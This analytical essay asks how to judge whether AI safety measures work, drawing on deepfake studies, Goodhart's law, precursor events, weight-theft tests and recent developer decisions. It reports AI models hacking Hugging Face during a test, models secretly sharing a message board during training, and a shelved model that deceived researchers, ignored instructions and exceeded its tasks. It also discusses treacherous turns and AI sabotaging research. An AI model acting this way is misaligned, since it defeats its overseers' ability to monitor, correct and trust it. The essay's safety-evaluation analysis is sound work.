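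Nobody knows how many people moved from X to Grok's app. Images that Grok made on X were public, while those made in the app are private unless users share them, so the restrictions also made any remaining harm harder for the public to see. Regulators may be able to see more. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes how Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, used formal powers to collect information from X, but the case was still open in October.

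The best study of displacement concerns deepfake pornography more generally. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish deepfake pornography of people without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for it, shut down. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened on three other sites.

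The researchers compared each site's deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections. They chose weights that made the mix match the deepfake section's activity as closely as possible before the bill passed, then used the mix to estimate what would have happened if the bill had not passed. Over the next five months, deepfake posts on the site they call Website A exceeded that estimate by 737 a week. Posts tagged as AI-generated on Website B exceeded it by 103 a week, and posts on a 4chan board for sexual requests exceeded it by 3,294 a week. The researchers read 1,000 of the board's opening posts, and 86% asked for deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as classmates and colleagues.

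Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the shutdown moved activity instead of suppressing it. They are right that the trade didn't shrink on these sites, but the evidence that it moved is weaker. The rise on Website A began in March, before the bill passed. AI image tools were also improving over the same period, which would increase posts in deepfake sections but not in the sections used for comparison. MrDeepfakes had averaged well under 200 posts a week over its lifetime, so its users alone probably can't explain the growth elsewhere. The study ended in September 2025, eight months before the law began requiring sites to remove images on request.

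An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect at the start of December 2026. Anyone who wants to know whether it works should start counting these images now on several services, including some that the ban doesn't cover.

### When the number becomes the goal

Publishing a rate pressures a company to lower it, which the company can do without making anyone safer. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them as controls. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, is now usually stated more broadly as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

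A chatbot company could halve its rate of harmful conversations by launching a homework helper that doubles its total conversations, even though just as many people would be harmed. It could also train its chatbot to recite a hotline number and change the subject whenever someone mentions suicide. Reviewers would then find fewer harmful replies, but people who needed to talk would get only a hotline number.

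A narrow definition can lead to the same thing, as it did with Grok. After X banned images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A count of bikinis would have fallen almost to zero. This might also explain some of the fall that AI Forensics measured, if its labelling model didn't treat a leotard as minimal attire.

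A company can make its failure rate harder to game by counting only conversations about self-harm in the denominator, and by publishing a second number that would get worse if the company gamed the first, such as the share of distressed users whom the chatbot refuses to help. Outsiders should also label some conversations using a definition that the company didn't use in training. If the company's rate falls by 60% and the outsiders' rate doesn't change, the chatbot has learned to score well under the company's definition without becoming safer.

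### Is it right to withhold a safeguard?

A holdback deliberately leaves some people without protection that the company hopes will work. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much doubt there is about the safeguard, how bad the harm is, and whether the company could learn the same thing another way.

A company can often estimate how many harmful replies users would have received without a safeguard while leaving it on for everyone. For a filter, reviewers can grade the blocked replies and a sample of the rest. If they find that the filter blocked 1,000 harmful replies and estimate that it missed 500, users would have received about 1,500 without it. For a retrained model, the company can generate the old model's reply to the same message and grade it without showing it to the user. Neither method puts anyone at risk, but neither can show what people do next, such as rewording a blocked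 request until it succeeds, or how a conversation would have continued after a different reply. Answering those questions requires comparing users who have the safeguard with users who don't.

The case for a controlled test is strongest when informed people disagree about whether the safeguard helps. A filter that cuts off conversations about suicide might protect some users and abandon others, and a company that never tests it could go on hurting people for years. The test can also be small. If the old model handles 10% of suicidal conversations badly and the new one 3.5%, a fall of 65%, then about 230 users in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 15 people would get a worse reply because of the test. With 1.2 million such users a week, the test could be finished in minutes.

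Putting fifteen people in danger is still serious. Medical trials accept such risks only with the participants' consent, and often with an independent board that can stop the trial early. A chatbot company should exclude children from safety tests, ask other users in advance whether they are willing to take part, and let someone outside the company end the test.

None of that would justify a holdback for Grok's image edits. The people at risk were the women and children in the photographs, who had no chance to consent, and rival chatbots were already refusing such requests.

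Staging avoids the ethical problem when a company can't protect everyone at once, perhaps because it needs to hire reviewers for each language or release the change gradually in case it breaks something. Some people have to wait, and drawing lots for the order is at least as fair as any other way of choosing. But if the safeguard is ready for everyone and the company delays it only to create a comparison group, the people who wait bear the same risk as people in a holdback.

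Sometimes a comparison group already exists and the company only has to disclose it. In January, X said it would apply further restrictions to Grok in places where such images are illegal, but it didn't name the places. With a list of the places and the dates the restrictions took effect, reporters could have compared Grok's responses to the same requests in countries with and without the restrictions.

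## Judging measures against disasters that have never happened

Researchers can compare the number of fake nude images in countries with and without a safeguard because thousands of these images exist. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone start a pandemic, because none has ever happened. Safety measures are meant to keep the number at zero, but it could also stay at zero for years by luck.

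*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a limit, enforced by outside assessors, on how much risk a company may run. Its example is less than 1% existential risk a month, meaning human extinction or something about as final. A company exactly at that limit would have an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of getting through a year without such a catastrophe, and a company with a tenth of the risk would have a 99% chance, so one year without a catastrophe would barely distinguish them.

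Because these catastrophes have never happened, assessors would have to judge a measure by other evidence, such as smaller failures, whether it blocks one of the steps towards a catastrophe, or a model of what would have happened without the measure.

### Small accidents and large ones

A forerunner event is a smaller failure, such as a near miss or a fault that a test catches before release, that might share its causes with a disaster. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, made the idea famous in 1931. He wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. These proportions are known as Heinrich's triangle. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce deaths in proportion.

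Fewer small accidents imply a lower risk of large ones only if both have the same causes. Non-slip flooring, for example, may halve a factory's minor injuries without making its boiler any less likely to explode.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An inquiry under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its American refineries for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. But injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. The vent stack involved in the disaster had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and those releases were better warnings.

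Statistical studies disagree about how well small accidents predict large ones. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and found in 2018 that those with more minor injuries were more likely to have a death. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found in 2000 that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower death rates among passengers. Fatal crashes were so rare that this result could be due to chance. The safer airlines may also have reported their incidents more honestly.

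America's nuclear regulator rates near misses by estimating how likely each serious fault was to end in damage to the reactor core. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The regulator's analysts put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000, which made the hole one of the most serious faults they had assessed.

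Suppose an AI regulator could estimate each incident's chance of becoming a catastrophe, as nuclear regulators do for reactor incidents. If 299 of a year's 300 incidents each had a one-in-a-million chance and the other had a 1-in-200 chance, that single incident would account for 94% of the risk. A safeguard that prevented only the 299 would cut the count from 300 to one but leave most of the risk. Nuclear engineers can make these estimates because they know how reactors fail and how often pumps and valves break, but nobody has comparable figures for the steps between a model disobeying an instruction and a catastrophe.

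### Would an AI disaster give warning?

A warning shot is a precursor event alarming enough to make people act. AI researchers disagree about whether one would come before a catastrophe and whether anyone would respond.

The argument for expecting warnings is that AI systems improve gradually. Models will probably be able to attempt something dangerous before they can succeed at it, and people will notice the clumsy attempts. Events in 2026 partly support this. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* says OpenAI discovered only afterwards that models had been able to use what amounted to a shared message board during months of training. Many people became far more alarmed about AI as a result.

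That episode also supports the pessimists, since the message board went unnoticed for months until something more dramatic happened. They argue that a more capable model might behave well until it could succeed at misbehaving, because it understood that people would stop it if it tried sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. The AI Futures Project also worries that future systems could sabotage AI research and train their successors to serve those systems instead of people. Visible failures could then become rarer as the danger grew.

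How much we can learn from a year without near misses depends on whether dangerous AI would produce near misses we can detect. Suppose it produces ten detectable near misses for every catastrophe. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 10%, we should expect about one near miss a year, and the chance of seeing none is 37%. If the risk is 1%, that chance is 90%. A year without near misses would then be fairly good evidence of the lower risk. But if dangerous models hide what they are doing, such a year is about equally likely at either level of risk.

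The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 hurt nobody, yet the White House responded by telling companies to report security incidents. Stronger measures may require a much worse event. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommends lobbying the federal government for a pause or a drastic slowdown only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one happens within six months. An incident that convinces specialists may still be too small to persuade Congress to act.

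### Blocking one step

A company can test whether a measure blocks a step on the way to disaster instead of waiting for forerunners. One such step is stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

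Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone tries to steal a model, a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds, and a 5% chance that the thieves then cause a catastrophe. The risk from theft is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 1%.

If better security cuts the chance of success to 10%, the risk falls to 0.25%.

The company can test the second number, though nobody can measure the last. It could hire ten separate teams to try to steal a dummy file before the security work and ten equally good teams to try afterwards. If eight succeed before and two after, the work almost certainly helped, because luck alone would produce a difference that large in its favour only about 1% of the time.

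This test is much more informative than a count of blocked thefts, because the count also rises when more thieves try, and it leaves out thefts that nobody noticed.

However, the hired teams may be less capable than a foreign intelligence service. There are also other routes to catastrophe. If those carry a 4% risk and theft carries 1%, cutting the risk from theft by three-quarters lowers the total only from about 5% to 4.25%.

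A company may also satisfy a rule about one step without reducing the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a number is harder to game than a promise to argue convincingly that a model is safe. But they say a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

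### Six weeks or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory in January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

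The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate is a modelled counterfactual, in which forecasters simulate the future with and without a measure and compare the dates on which AI reaches some milestone.

The AI Futures Project's model works in three stages, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains:

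1. AI automates coding. The model estimates how much more progress this requires and how fast computing power, research staff and AI's own help will provide it.
2. AI automates research. Companies can now write code quickly but lack the computing power to run every experiment, so the pace depends on how well AI chooses experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste.
3. AI improves itself. Each advance may make the next one faster, or good ideas may become so hard to find that progress slows.

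Since nobody knows the right values for many of the inputs, the forecasters run the model many times with different values and report the median result.

The modelled delay is short largely because Anthropic is postponing one training run without stopping its research. The run that starts in January can use whatever the company's researchers have learned by then. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The same model gives much larger effects for a waiting period after training, during which a company may not use the new AI system for AI research. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14.

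| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Their results fit Lifland's, but they used the same forecasting model, so the agreement is not evidence that the model's assumptions are right.

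The forecast depends heavily on those assumptions. In 2025 the forecasters wrote that only some of their inputs came from data and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Their model at first relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the input that sets whether each doubling of that length is easier than the last. Changing this input could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the old method and said they now preferred to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

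Three months later, events diverged from the new version too. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's November report that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then below 4%. They now expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

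A model can be wrong about dates and still be roughly right about a delay. If it predicts automation a year too early both with and without the measure, the errors cancel. But an error about how much progress comes from new pretraining runs would not cancel, because the size of the delay depends directly on that amount. The estimate of two to three days is good evidence that six weeks without pretraining would delay automation much less than six weeks without research, but weak evidence for the exact number.

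The estimate also leaves out the main reason for the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company primarily wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. If engineers use the six weeks to make the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it. If the engineers achieve nothing, postponing those capabilities by the full six weeks might not help much.

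For now, outsiders can't be sure that Anthropic gave anything up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is possible, but METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle the question more directly by comparing how the company had planned to use its computers in November and December with how it used them.

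### From days to probabilities

An estimate of days still has to be converted into an estimate of harm, whereas *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the probability of catastrophe directly. In the model, a company divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Shifting some computing power from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting probability is lower.

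The first result looks twice as good almost entirely because it starts from a higher risk. A probability p corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − p), which is the number of catastrophes we would expect if they could keep happening. The extra research roughly halves this hazard in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Nobody can measure the starting hazard, and the halving depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces danger. The model is therefore more useful for comparing ways to pay for safety research than for estimating how many lives it would save.

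### The model that OpenAI kept back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

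This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. A company that tested its models only for show would have little reason to give up a launch so close to the date. Gangwar describes a model that promised to be a major improvement, which makes it less likely that OpenAI used safety as an excuse to drop a disappointing product.

The harm that the decision prevented is much harder to estimate. Users might have caught most of the model's unauthorised actions, or one of those actions might have destroyed a company's records. OpenAI could learn more by giving GPT-6.1 Astra copies of tasks from its predecessor's users, in a sealed environment, and letting outsiders count the unauthorised actions of both models. Suppose the older model took one such action in 10,000 tasks and the shelved one took three. At 100 million tasks a week, the decision would have prevented about 20,000 unauthorised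 actions weekly. This would be a useful estimate of everyday harm, but it would not show whether the model could have caused a catastrophe.

Keeping a model from the public also does little about dangers inside the company. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### The pull of harms that are easy to count

Some people will object that asking for visible success is dangerous because it draws money and talent towards harms that are easy to count. Suppose a funder can pay for either a filter that prevents 200 injuries a year or research that lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe killing ten million people from 1% to 0.9%. The research would save an average of 10,000 lives a year. But it would raise the chance of ten years without a catastrophe only from 90.4% to 91.4%, a difference too small for the public to observe. A funder who insisted on visible results would choose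 the filter and prevent far less harm on average.

There may also be too little time to collect results. Jurkovic thinks that in many cases where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a government that waits several years for evidence would act too late in those cases.

The objection has merit, but the 0.1-point reduction that makes the research look so valuable is a guess, often made by the people seeking the money. Supporters can make almost any project look worthwhile if they can choose a tiny probability and multiply it by ten million lives. If the true reduction is zero, the research is a hidden failure that could use up money and careers for decades.

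A reasonable compromise is to fund work whose success nobody can see, as long as the people doing it state in advance what would count as failure. The commitments below are invented examples.

| Measure | Test that its supporters agree to | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| A delay to improve security | Ten outside teams try to steal a dummy file before training resumes | More than two succeed |
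| A rule against releasing deceptive models | Outsiders secretly include a model trained to deceive among those awaiting release | The company approves it |
| Monitoring for forerunner events | An auditor plants 20 simulated escape attempts in the company's records | Staff miss more than four |
| A forecasting model used to set policy | The forecasters publish probabilities for next year's pace of progress | The outcome is one they gave less than a 5% chance |

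The AI Futures Project has come close to meeting the last of these. It published its forecasts in August. When METR's report suggested in November that the forecasts were badly wrong, the project said so and began looking for the reason.

Such a test can reveal a problem early, although passing it doesn't prove that a measure will prevent a catastrophe. Researchers can usually propose one even for work that may take many years. A team trying to detect deception from a model's internal activity could agree to try its method by the end of 2027 on ten models from another laboratory, five of them secretly trained to deceive. Someone who picked five at random would have a 1 in 252 chance of identifying them all. If the team did no better than guessing, its approach might still work one day, but its funders would have good reason to ask what went wrong before paying for another year.
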